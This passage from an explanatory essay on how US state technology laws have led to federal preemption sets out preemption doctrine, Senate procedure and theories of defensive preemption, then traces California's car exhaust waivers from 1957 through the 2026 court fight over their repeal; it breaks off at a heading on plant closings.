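# State laws that came before federal ones in US technology regulation, and what they suggest for frontier AI

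## How state and federal law interact, and why one may lead to the other

On many subjects in the United States, either the federal government or the states may make law first. States have often acted first on new technologies and industrial hazards. California set limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s, before any federal limit existed, and in 2014 Vermont required food companies to label genetically modified products. Congress has sometimes followed with a national law, sometimes replaced strict state rules with weaker ones, and sometimes passed nothing. Since 2024, several states have considered bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some have passed them. The earlier cases offer some evidence about when Congress might act, how strict its rules would be, and how hard they would be to change.

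### Powers of the states and of Congress

States have a general power, called the police power, to legislate for public health, safety and welfare unless the Constitution or a valid federal law takes that power away. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The most important of these for business regulation is the power over interstate commerce, which reaches nearly every industry that sells across state lines. Both levels of government can therefore regulate most fields, as Glicksman and Levy (2007) explain in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*. When state and federal law conflict, valid federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause.

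A large state can change how a national industry works by regulating what firms sell there. California bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight pens, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from hogs raised elsewhere. Pork producers challenged the rule and lost. Legal Planet's *The Legal Barricades Protecting State Climate Policy* (2025) recounts that all the Supreme Court Justices rejected a doctrine under which lower courts had struck down state laws for reaching beyond the state's borders.

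Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides it into express and implied forms. In *express preemption*, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. A 1978 law, for instance, forbids states to regulate airline fares, routes or services. Implied preemption has two kinds. Courts find the first, *field preemption*, where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot regulate in that field. Nuclear safety is such a field, but the Supreme Court let Virginia ban uranium mining because, Legal Planet notes, mining comes before the reactor and waste stages that federal law governs.

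*Conflict preemption* occurs when a firm cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, federal law requires generic drug makers to copy the brand-name label, so they cannot also meet a state duty to print a stronger warning. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the state duty must give way. The obstruction test, also called "frustration of purpose" (Duke University, 2022), is looser because it leaves judges to decide what Congress's purpose was.

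Judges are supposed to start with a presumption against preemption, under which federal law leaves the states' traditional powers alone unless displacing them was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". But the Congressional Research Service found that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express preemption at all. Whether a state law survives therefore depends heavily on a few words in the federal statute.

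Those words mainly determine whether states may go further than Congress did. A *federal floor* is a minimum standard that leaves states free to be stricter. The Clean Water Act sets a floor, as did most pollution statutes of the 1970s, according to Glicksman's *From Cooperative to Inoperative Federalism*. A *federal ceiling* forbids states to be stricter. For example, no state may require anything on a pesticide label beyond what federal law requires. Glicksman and Levy point out that a floor needs little justification, since a lax state rule could never excuse a breach of a federal one. A ceiling does need justification, usually the cost to firms, because a stricter state rule doesn't hinder enforcement of the federal standard.

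A *savings clause* is a passage in a federal statute that says which state laws survive it. The pesticide statute sets a ceiling on state labeling rules, but its savings clause lets states restrict a pesticide's sale or use. Such clauses protect less than they appear to. The federal car-safety statute preserves liability under common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the statute, read with this clause, did not expressly displace a suit against a carmaker but did displace it by implication. Two years later, however, a similar clause in a boat-safety law helped a suit against an engine maker survive.

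A *waiver* is permission for a state to keep its own rule where federal law would otherwise displace it. California has relied on waivers for its car exhaust standards since a 1967 federal law. A *sunset clause* ends a law or a ban on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons had a sunset clause and lapsed in 2004.

A *moratorium* bars states from making or enforcing laws for a set time, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rule to replace them, but the Senate removed it from the bill. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found that it typically displaces state law only when it supplies a federal rule. They add that the Supreme Court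 has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

### Why most bills need sixty votes

The Senate can pass a bill by a simple majority, but its rules put no general limit on debate, so opponents can block a bill by refusing to let debate end. Ending this tactic, called a filibuster, takes sixty of the 100 senators, and neither party has held sixty seats since early 2010. Almost any regulatory statute therefore needs votes from both parties.

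Two procedures let the Senate act without sixty votes. *Budget reconciliation* limits debate on bills about spending, taxes and debt, so a majority can pass them. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and a safety standard or licensing requirement would usually fail that test. The sponsors of the 2025 moratorium tried to pass it through reconciliation. The *Congressional Review Act* of 1996 lets a majority of each chamber cancel a federal agency's recent rule, if the president signs, and bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again without new legislation. Congress can use the act only to cancel rules. A majority party can therefore use these procedures to remove regulation, or to attach conditions to funding, far more easily than to build a new regulatory system.

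Sponsors can also attach a contested provision to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. This makes it harder for members to vote no, because they would be opposing the whole bill, though the number of votes needed stays the same. In November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defence authorization act to displace state AI laws, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

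So a theory of how state laws lead to federal ones has to explain why enough senators on both sides would prefer a federal law to leaving things as they are, not just why somebody would want one.

### Learning from state experiments

The oldest account treats the states as places to try out policies. Its best-known statement is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), which Justice Harlan Stone joined. In 1925 Oklahoma had made ice a public utility and required anyone opening an ice plant to get a licence, which the state could refuse where existing plants met the need. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the requirement down. Brandeis pointed to Oklahoma's seventeen years of experience in regulating the trade. He argued that judges should be slow to stop a state from trying a new economic policy, since "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve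 as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country.

Brandeis was arguing about what courts should permit. Later readers added the idea that Congress then adopts what worked. For that to happen, a state must be willing to try a rule whose effects nobody knows, and the effects must be clear enough for outsiders to judge. Members of Congress must then look at the results and give them more weight than the question of who gains and who loses.

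Legal scholars usually trace the doubt about the first of these steps to Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). A state that experiments suffers the consequences if the policy fails, while other states can wait and easily copy it if it succeeds. Suppose that knowing whether a rule works is worth 5 to each of two similar states, and that a state loses 3 by trying it. Either state alone would try the rule for a net gain of 2, but each does better if the other goes first, because it then gains the full 5. If the loss is 6, neither state will try the rule, although the knowledge is worth 10 to the two of them together.

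Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, worked this out formally. Rose-Ackerman's own model, Strumpf notes, rewards politicians for doing better than their neighbours but does not let them respond to one another's choices. In Strumpf's version each of two regions chooses between a familiar policy, with a payoff set at zero, and an untried one with an expected first-period payoff of *m*, which may be negative. A region whose neighbour is already experimenting will join in only if

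*m* + β(*V*<sub>both</sub> − *V*<sub>neighbour</sub>) > 0

where β is the weight it puts on the future, *V*<sub>both</sub> is the expected later payoff if both regions run the trial, and *V*<sub>neighbour</sub> is that payoff if only the neighbour does. The more alike the regions are, the more the neighbour's result already reveals, and the less there is to gain from a second trial. Free-riding also gets worse as the number of regions grows. The conclusion changes when several untried policies are available, because a region then learns more from testing something its neighbour is not testing. In the model a central government has to impose one policy everywhere, so it can test only one at a time.

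Elections also affect how much states experiment, though less neatly than the model suggests. In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann studied the years around the 1996 US welfare reform. They found that governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little, and that governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election.

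Still, states do innovate, partly because national advocacy groups draft bills and offer them to many legislatures, which spares each state much of the work. Another reason may be that a state regulating a national industry does not bear the whole cost itself. California's pork rule, for example, falls largely on farmers who do not vote there. The waiting problem should be mildest when states regulate national industries, as they do in most technology regulation.

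There is more evidence against the last step, in which Congress learns from the results. Posner (2010), in *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms*, observed that most bold federal proposals began in several states, and gave highways, special education and air quality standards as examples. That pattern does not show that anyone checked whether the ideas worked. Legislatures can copy laws with very little checking. Strumpf recounts that ten states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Congress also sometimes acts before any results exist. President Obama signed the federal law that displaced Vermont's food-labelling rule less than a month after the rule took effect.

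### Defensive preemption

That episode makes more sense if the pressure on Congress came from the companies that had to comply. In 1985 Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that industries helped bring about the first major federal air pollution laws. Carmakers and soft coal producers faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state rules, so they went to Congress for a single national standard. DeShazo and Freeman, in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), named this idea defensive preemption theory. In defensive preemption, an industry asks for a uniform federal rule to escape stricter or conflicting state rules.

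The argument assumes that firms sell one product nationally and save money by making only one version of it, and that state rules differ or soon will. It also assumes that firms expect the federal rule to actually displace the state rules and to cost them less than the state rules would.

Whether a firm supports federal regulation can depend on how many differing state rules it faces and how much each rule costs. If a firm faces *k* differing state rules that each cost *c* to obey, it prefers a single federal rule costing *F* when *kc* > *F*. For example, if *c* is $2 million and *F* is $5 million, two state rules cost the firm $4 million, so it is better off without the federal rule. A third state rule raises the total to $6 million, and the firm then supports federal regulation.

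Carmakers in the 1960s behaved much like this firm. They opposed California's limits and, once these became law, argued that California was a special case that no one else needed to follow. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own rules. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the industry had learned that it could tolerate two standards but not more.

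Complying with *k* states' rules often costs less than *kc* because the rules overlap. If a second state copies most of the first state's law, a firm can reuse its paperwork, tests and staff. Let *s* be the share of each additional rule that is new. The total cost is then *c*[1 + (*k* − 1)*s*], so if *s* is one-tenth, each additional state adds only a tenth of *c*.

| States with a rule | Cost if every rule is different ($ million) | Cost if each new rule is nine-tenths the same ($ million) |
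|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 3.8 |
| 17 | 34.0 | 5.2 |

The firm wants a $5 million federal law after three states have acted if their rules are wholly different, but only after seventeen if the rules are nearly identical. States that copy one another closely may therefore spread a policy across much of the country while removing the industry's main reason to seek a federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins made a similar argument in September 2025 about the frontier-model bills then before three states. They judged the bills' transparency and whistleblower provisions to be largely alike.

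A single state's rule can be enough if it costs firms more than the federal alternative (*c* > *F*). Vermont's labelling law came close, since food companies print packaging for a national market and the federal replacement was far weaker. But firms were also counting laws that were not yet in force. Connecticut and Maine had passed labelling laws that would take effect if enough other states joined, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. So *k* is better read as the number of rules a firm expects, not the number in force.

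Firms also can't be sure that a federal law will replace state ones. If it only sets a floor, a firm pays to comply with the federal rule and may still have to pay to comply with the state ones. Let *p* be the chance that the final statute displaces state law, and suppose for simplicity that the federal and state rules do not overlap. The firm's expected cost under a federal law is *F* + (1 − *p*)*kc*, which is lower than *kc* only when *pkc* > *F*. With an even chance of preemption, the firm in the example waits until six states have acted instead of three. Industry support for a federal bill is therefore likely to depend on its preemption clause.

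In a study of climate policy, DeShazo and Freeman argued that state laws also leave people who want strict regulation unsatisfied, because rules in a few states do not solve a national problem. These campaigners therefore go to Congress too, and for a time both they and the firms want a federal statute. They called this "hitting the regulatory sweet spot", though their forecast of an early federal law proved wrong. The formula roughly describes the bargain that follows. Firms will accept a federal rule that costs them up to *kc*, so the more states have passed differing laws, the stricter the national rule that campaigners can hold out for.

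Nutrition labels on food fit this pattern well. In the late 1980s many states considered labelling bills, and manufacturers asked Congress for one national rule. State leaders feared that it would be weak and that federal officials would enforce it from a distance. Congress settled the dispute by writing strict rules that states could enforce but not change, and the administration of George H. W. Bush, which had doubted the need for preemption, came to accept it. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from this and similar cases that federal action is most likely after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. One reason it becomes less likely after that may be that firms that have already paid to comply with state rules would save less from a national one.

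### The search for a federal floor

State governments, as well as industry, sometimes want Congress to act. Suppose voters in a state want cleaner air, but its factories could move to a state with looser rules. Officials may then hold back, and if every state does the same, all of them end up with weaker rules than their voters want. Economists call this a race to the bottom. A federal minimum ends it, because factories no longer gain by moving to another state. States also want federal rules when pollution drifts in from a neighboring state, since they cannot regulate its source. DeShazo and Freeman report that state and local governments in heavily polluted places led the campaign for federal air quality minimums, under pressure from voters to act and afraid of losing industry to states with looser rules. DeShazo and Freeman also concede that these two motives do not fully explain why environmental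 regulation became federal in the early 1970s.

Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, disputes the starting point. On Johnston's reading of the record, states and cities with serious air pollution were already regulating it around 1970 and did not need Congress to act first. A federal law could, however, give them an advantage over less developed states in the South and West, which had clean air and were competing for their factories.

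Johnston introduces the economics with an example of three states, each with a polluted lake that would cost $100 to clean. The benefit of cleaning is $20 in the first state, $110 in the second and $150 in the third. If each state decides for itself, the second and third clean their lakes and the country gains $60. If a national legislature must choose one rule for all, those two states outvote the first and all three clean their lakes. The total benefit is then $280 and the total cost $300, so the country loses $20.

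In that example the majority gains nothing from its victory, since its own lakes would have been clean either way. In Johnston's theory, the majority does have a motive, because rules that raise the cost of building in undeveloped states protect jobs and factories in developed ones. Industry and workers in the old industrial states can therefore join local environmentalists in supporting a federal minimum, with allies among opponents of development in the undeveloped states. Johnston's main example is the Clean Air Act's program for regions with clean air, which required pollution controls at individual plants there. The Clean Water Act won support more simply, by subsidising clean-up in industrial areas. By the same reasoning, Johnston argues that Congress had passed no climate law because most states depended on coal or gas for electricity and would have lost from one.

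The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a governor who fears losing factories to a laxer state and one who hopes to keep them by raising that state's costs would both ask Congress for a federal minimum. Evidence that states were already regulating supports Johnston's theory, but not decisively, since they might have regulated more strictly without the threat of competition. A better test is who voted for the federal minimum and where it changed anything. If Johnston is right, it should have forced changes mainly in a minority of states that did not want it.

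Either way the result is a federal floor, which doesn't help a firm that wants to escape strict state rules. Because of the Senate's sixty-vote threshold, campaigners who want a minimum and firms that want a maximum can each usually find enough senators to block the other's bill. A statute that passes therefore tends to give something to both, through a ceiling on state rules for some subjects, a savings clause preserving state law for others, or a waiver for the state that acted first.

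### What to compare across the cases

The historical cases can be compared on three outcomes. *Timing* is the number of years between the first state law on a subject and the first general federal statute on it. Where states have acted but no such statute has followed, the years so far are only a lower limit. *Stringency* is how much a rule demands, measured against the strictest state rule in force when the federal law passed. A federal law can therefore tighten the rules for most of the country and still be weaker than the strictest state's rule. *Lock-in* occurs when an early legal choice persists after the reasons for it have weakened. The Senate's sixty-vote threshold makes this more likely, because amending a statute is generally as hard as passing one.

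The cases below were chosen for study rather than drawn at random from American regulation. They lean towards disputes prominent enough for scholars to write about, and they leave out the many state laws that no one in Congress considered copying or displacing. The share that ended in a federal statute is therefore a poor guide to how likely one is for any new subject. The cases are more useful for checking whether firms in a given case faced conflicting rules, who asked Congress to act, and what each side gave up to get a law.

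## Car exhaust rules, 1957 to 2026

Carmakers are the standard example of defensive preemption, in which an industry asks for a federal rule to escape state ones. They got most of what they wanted in 1967, when Congress banned states from setting exhaust standards for new cars but let California keep setting its own. That exception has lasted almost sixty years, and Congress later let other states adopt California's standards. Since 2025, Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have cancelled, or tried to cancel, several of the federal permissions California needs to enforce those standards.

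### California's first rules

Smog in Los Angeles grew much worse during and after the Second World War, as factories and people arrived. In 1947 California let its counties form air pollution control districts. Los Angeles formed the country's first, which banned backyard incinerators and set limits for smokestacks. Arie Haagen-Smit of the California Institute of Technology then worked out how ozone, the main component of smog, forms in the air. He also identified cars as a major source of smog.

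Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county, but the county's lawyers advised that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market.

According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), California began regulating vehicle emissions in 1957. The first state law on cars in the study's chronology came two years later, when the legislature told the health department to set air quality standards and work out what vehicle controls were needed to meet them. In 1961 the state required carmakers to control the gases that leak past an engine's pistons into the crankcase, which they did with a hose and a valve that fed the gases back into the engine. In 1964 California set the nation's first limits on hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide in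 exhaust, starting with 1966 models.

The federal government did little in these years except fund research and study the problem. Congress first provided for national emission standards in 1965, eight years after California started but only one year after the state set its exhaust limits. The length of the federal delay therefore depends heavily on which state action counts as the first.

### What carmakers asked for

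After carmakers failed to stop California's limits, they called the state a special case. This made commercial sense while California acted alone, because a company could build a separate version for that state and keep selling its ordinary cars elsewhere. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that once New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering rules, the industry asked for national standards instead.

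James Quigley, an assistant secretary in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, made much the same case in the 1965 hearings, telling a Senate subcommittee that states could not solve the exhaust problem one at a time. Quigley imagined being a carmaker facing different laws in Delaware, the District of Columbia, Maryland, and Pennsylvania. "You would go out of your mind," Quigley said, trying to design engines to suit them all. The National Research Council concluded that Congress provided for national standards mainly because of this testimony.

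Quigley was describing something that had not happened yet. California was the only state with final exhaust standards, and it still was the following March. Congress was responding to rules it expected states to pass.

The 1965 act gave Quigley's department the power to set emission standards for new cars nationwide, but it did not expressly forbid states to set their own, so carmakers faced a federal standard without protection from differing state ones. At congressional hearings in 1967, witnesses reported that several states were preparing to follow California. Manufacturers argued that the way they built cars called for a single national standard, and that anything else would put undue economic strain on the industry. Dean Coston, a deputy undersecretary in the same department, warned of confusion and asked Congress to displace state standards explicitly.

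Committees in both chambers agreed. The Senate committee expected differing standards to disrupt the industry and raise prices for buyers. The House committee stressed that carmakers make design decisions long before a car goes on sale, so they need clear and consistent answers about what the law will require. Congress then barred every state from adopting or enforcing any standard on emissions from new motor vehicles. This ban, a federal ceiling in the terms used above, is still in the Clean Air Act.

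### The exception for California

The first plan in 1967 was to displace state standards in all fifty states. California's members of Congress persuaded their colleagues to make an exception. The statute directs the federal government to waive the ban on state standards, on certain conditions, for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966. It doesn't name California, but only California had met that deadline. New York and Pennsylvania, whose plans had helped bring the industry to Congress, were too late.

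The Senate committee supported an exception for California partly because it found that only that state had shown "compelling and extraordinary" circumstances that might justify stricter standards than the rest of the country needed. Carmakers had made a similar argument a few years earlier, when they wanted to keep California's rules from spreading, so they could not easily deny that the state needed special treatment. The committee also thought that the industry could manage one variation from the national standards at a reasonable cost.

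Two members of Congress from California also argued that the rest of the country could learn from the state. Representative John Moss called its work "a unique laboratory" for control devices, and Senator George Murphy said that the whole country would benefit from what California tested. A federal appeals court later noted that carmakers had feared fifty-one standards and asked for one, but ended up with two, California's and the federal government's.

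### The first federal limits and the 1970 act

The first federal exhaust limits took effect with model year 1968. The National Research Council describes them as California's standards, adopted nationally two years after California, but its grams-per-mile figures for passenger cars differ slightly between the two.

| Model year | Hydrocarbons, federal | Hydrocarbons, California | Carbon monoxide, federal | Carbon monoxide, California | Nitrogen oxides, federal | Nitrogen oxides, California |
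|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 8.7 | 8.7 | 90 | 90 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1966 | none | 4.3 | none | 44 | none | none |
| 1968 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 34 | 44 | none | none |
| 1970 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 34 | 23 | none | none |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 15 | 9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1977 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 15 | 9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1982 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

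In substance, the federal government copied California's 1966 exhaust limits, and its version was at least as strict. California's limits cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 51% each from the uncontrolled level, while the federal limits cut hydrocarbons by 53% and carbon monoxide by 62%. Some of the difference may come from how the two governments certified cars, which these figures don't capture.

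It is less clear that Congress had learned anything from California's results, because the first cars that had to meet the state's exhaust limits were only just reaching showrooms in 1965. Congress could see that a state had passed such a rule and that manufacturers expected to comply, but it could not yet know how well the controls worked on the road.

By 1970 California was ahead again, with limits of 2.2 grams for hydrocarbons and 23 for carbon monoxide. Congress then went much further in the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which called for cuts of 90% in hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides by model years 1975 and 1976. A 90% cut from the 1970 federal limits gives 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 of carbon monoxide, the limits that later took effect. These were less than a fifth of California's 1970 limit for hydrocarbons and about a seventh of its limit for carbon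 monoxide.

Nobody in 1970 knew how carmakers would meet the bill's exhaust limits. Edmund Muskie, its chief Senate sponsor, said that protecting public health might mean asking industries for "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The National Research Council uses the term "technology forcing" when regulators set a limit and a deadline before the means of meeting the limit are ready for the market. Los Angeles County's lawyers had ruled out the same approach in the 1950s.

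Federal limits tightened more slowly than planned. The hydrocarbon limit did not fall to 0.41 grams until 1980, and the carbon monoxide limit did not fall to 3.4 grams until 1981. The nitrogen oxide limit was still 1.0 gram in 1993, well short of a 90% cut. But carmakers did adopt the technology to reduce emissions. No new American car had a catalytic converter in model year 1974, but about 81% had one that treated hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide a year later. By 1981 carmakers were introducing the three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides.

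Defensive preemption explains the 1967 ban well, but not the 1970 act. Carmakers already had a limit on state rules, so they had nothing to gain from a much stricter federal standard. The National Research Council attributes the act to frustration that the country had made so little progress on air pollution. By moving the decision to Washington, the industry had escaped a collection of state rules, but it had also enabled Congress to tighten the rules everywhere with a single vote.

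### How other states came to share the exception

The 1970 act also set deadlines for meeting national air quality standards. Many states were missing those deadlines, but the 1967 ban prevented them from requiring cleaner new cars. In 1977 Congress let them adopt vehicle standards identical to California's, provided that California and the adopting state each adopted the standards at least two years before the model year began. EPA could not require states to do this.

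The House committee reasoned that the change would not unduly burden carmakers, because they had to build cars to California's standards anyway. That was true of design and testing, but each state that copied California increased the number of cars manufacturers had to build to the stricter standard and made it harder for them to treat California as a small separate market.

In 1977 Congress also changed the test for a waiver. The 1967 act had required every California standard to be at least as protective as the matching federal one, but now the state's standards only had to be as protective when taken together. As the figures above show, from 1982 California allowed twice as much carbon monoxide as the federal government but less than half as much nitrogen oxide, which would have been hard to defend under the old test. The House committee wanted EPA to give California the benefit of the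 doubt and to refuse a waiver only on clear and compelling evidence that the state had acted unreasonably. EPA can still refuse a waiver if the state doesn't need its standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions, or if carmakers lack the technology or the time to comply.

New York and Massachusetts became the first states to use the right to copy California's rules, in the early 1990s. By then Congress had given manufacturers one more protection. The 1990 amendments bar a state that copies California from doing anything that has the effect of creating a "third vehicle", meaning a car that differs from both the California version and the federal one. Neither the House nor the Senate bill had contained this clause. The committee that reconciled the two bills added it, citing the burden on manufacturers.

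Carmakers soon tried to use the clause in court. They argued that they would have to build a third version of their cars because different fuel in other states could harm emission controls and cold weather would weaken the batteries of electric cars designed for California. EPA and the courts rejected this, holding that changing a car to suit a colder state is a marketing choice and that the clause covers only changes that impose an undue burden.

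Even before the disputes of 2025, Congress had narrowed the states' powers over some other kinds of engine, although the exception for cars had grown. The 1990 amendments barred every state, including California, from regulating new locomotives and the smaller engines used in farming and construction. A later law barred other states from copying California's rules for petrol engines under 50 horsepower, such as those in lawnmowers.

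### Did California work as a laboratory?

By 2006, Moss's and Murphy's prediction could be checked against four decades of experience. The National Research Council found that California had usually led EPA on cars and small petrol engines, while EPA had usually led on heavy diesel vehicles. California limited fuel vapour from cars one year before the federal government did, and required computers that warn drivers of failing emission controls two years before a comparable federal rule. Some manufacturers had already begun selling an earlier version of those computers nationwide, though no federal rule required it.

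California's experiments had mixed results. The state saw early that it had to regulate fuel together with engines. Its attempt to move drivers to methanol failed, but an oil company responded by developing a cleaner petrol to compete. The best-known failure was the 1990 mandate for zero-emission vehicles, which was meant to bring large numbers of battery cars to market. Few people wanted the cars then available, and the state revised the mandate, though later hybrid cars drew on some of the research done for it.

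According to the study, using a state as a laboratory for regulation had two advantages. If a required technology failed to appear, only part of the country suffered. California's air regulators could also amend a rule quickly when conditions changed, whereas EPA had historically revised its vehicle standards only when Congress told or authorised it to.

California's share of the improvement in car emissions is hard to determine because federal and state standards both contributed. By 2004 a new car in good order emitted 95% to 99% less exhaust pollution per mile than a 1967 model. Catalytic converters, probably the largest single advance, spread across the country after the 1970 federal act. California helped speed this up. Carmakers put three-way catalysts on all their California models in 1980, a year before the matching federal standard took effect. The two governments seem to have pushed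 each other forward, which is somewhat different from a state experimenting and Congress then adopting what worked.

Manufacturers objected to the spread of California's standards to other states because of the cost of producing more California-certified engines and distributing different products to different states. They also disliked the risk of extending an experiment with unproven technology to more of the national market. And they argued that states overestimated the benefits, because California's standards often cleaned the air little more than the federal ones did.

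The study could not determine how large these costs were. Manufacturers kept their figures secret, and car prices were a poor guide because firms spread the cost of emission controls over many models or absorbed it in lower profits. Forecasts were unreliable too, since companies often met a standard with a different technology from the one regulators had assumed. California's own estimates left out costs in states that might later copy its rules. The study called for a thorough analysis of costs, yet concluded that the program had been "beneficial overall". That is a reasonable judgement about air quality, but with costs so poorly known, the study did not show that the benefits were worth what buyers and manufacturers paid.

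### Waivers in practice

California needs a new waiver each time it sets or substantially revises a standard. Neither California nor any state that copies the standard can enforce it until EPA grants the waiver. EPA has granted most requests. It refused several, in whole or in part, in the early 1970s, but delay later became the greater problem. California requested a waiver in August 1990 for its rules on diagnostic computers in cars from model year 1994 onwards, and EPA granted it in October 1996. EPA approved another set of standards, for model years 1996 to 1998, in August 1999, after all three model years had ended.

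The National Research Council recommended a fast track for uncontroversial requests and a time limit of two years or less for the others. It thought a fast track was possible under existing law because EPA had always held that a waiver was not a "rule". Federal agencies must follow more elaborate procedures to make rules than to decide individual requests. Whether a waiver is a rule seemed like a procedural detail in 2006, but it has since become the central legal question about the exception.

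### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Congress cancelled the waiver behind California's plan to phase out petrol cars by 2035. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's emission rules. EPA had sent the waiver to Congress for repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which avoids the Senate's sixty-vote threshold. California sued, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

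On June 12, 2026, EPA sent Congress four more waivers, covering cars, trucks and lawn and garden equipment. Earlier administrations had granted them between 2009 and 2024. Reichmuth (2026) pointed out in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that some of the standards dated back as far as 2004 and carmakers were already meeting them. The older rules mattered because they would still apply if California's newest ones were overturned. Guillén (2026) reported in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* that without the older rules, carmakers would face no federal or state limits on tailpipe greenhouse gases.

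California sued again. EPA replied that the Congressional Review Act allowed Congress to review the waivers and barred the courts from ruling on the matter, according to Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*. Beryl Howell, the federal district judge in Washington who heard the case, seemed torn at a hearing on August 19. She worried that agencies could decide "willy-nilly" what counts as a rule, but also questioned whether the court had jurisdiction, Guillén (2026) reported in *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback*.

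On September 2 Howell issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026) explains the reasoning. The Congressional Review Act covers rules but not orders, and for decades EPA had said that California's waivers were not rules. Either EPA had changed their legal status in 2026, which was itself an agency action that a court could review, or it had given Congress the wrong label for them. Howell wrote that EPA was asking the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" and found that California was likely to win.

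Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that Howell ordered EPA to do everything in its power to restore the position before June. The order applied to EPA and did not forbid Congress to vote, but it could still be effective because the Senate's fast procedure depends on an agency having submitted a rule.

Nine days later Howell ruled that EPA had also acted improperly in sending Congress California's rules on ocean-going ships and harbour craft. House leaders planned to vote on repealing those rules anyway. On September 15 the administration appealed against the September 2 ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*).

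The Senate had expected to vote on some of the four vehicle waivers in September, but did not. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that the Senate had effectively run out of time under its own rules by November 4. That day, Majority Leader John Thune and other senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the injunction. They argued that Howell had usurped Congress's authority over its own procedures and ignored a limit that the statute expressly places on the courts. If the appeals court agrees about that limit, it could overturn the injunction without deciding whether a waiver is a rule.

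### How secure the exception is now

The clause that Congress wrote in 1967 is still law for cars, and Congress strengthened it in 1977. Repealing it would take an ordinary statute, which in practice needs sixty votes in the Senate.

But the clause does not itself let California enforce anything. The state needs waivers from the federal EPA, which can delay them, refuse them or, as in 2026, try to reclassify them. California has received more than 100, by Dow's (2026) count in *Vehicle emissions fight score update*. If waivers count as rules, the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel one by simple majority with the president's signature, and EPA cannot then grant a substantially similar waiver unless Congress passes a new law. Nobody could have written protection against this into the clause in 1967, because Congress did not pass the act until 1996.

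The bargain has also changed for carmakers. In 1967, and again with the third-vehicle clause, Congress kept emission rules from requiring more than two versions of a car, but it did not limit how expensive the second version could become or how much of the market it could cover. In the 1970s the California car was an ordinary car with better emission controls, sold in one state. By the 2020s California was planning to end the sale of petrol cars, and sixteen or seventeen other states, depending on the count, had adopted at least some of its standards. Carmakers had put up with a second standard for decades, but some of the largest lobbied against this one.

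That explanation fits the 2025 repeal better than the 2026 attempt. Carmakers already comply with the older standards, so they would save less if those standards ended. Fossil fuel trade groups argued on EPA's side in court. Their members have good reason to oppose rules that reduce demand for fuel, regardless of how many versions of a car the carmakers have to build. The 1967 compromise was between California and the carmakers, and it gave the fuel industry no reason to defend the exception.

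Cancelling the waivers would end the exception but leave the other half of the compromise, the ban on state standards, in place. The ban has no expiry date, and it would still apply if the federal government weakened its own limits.

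## Advance notice of plant closings

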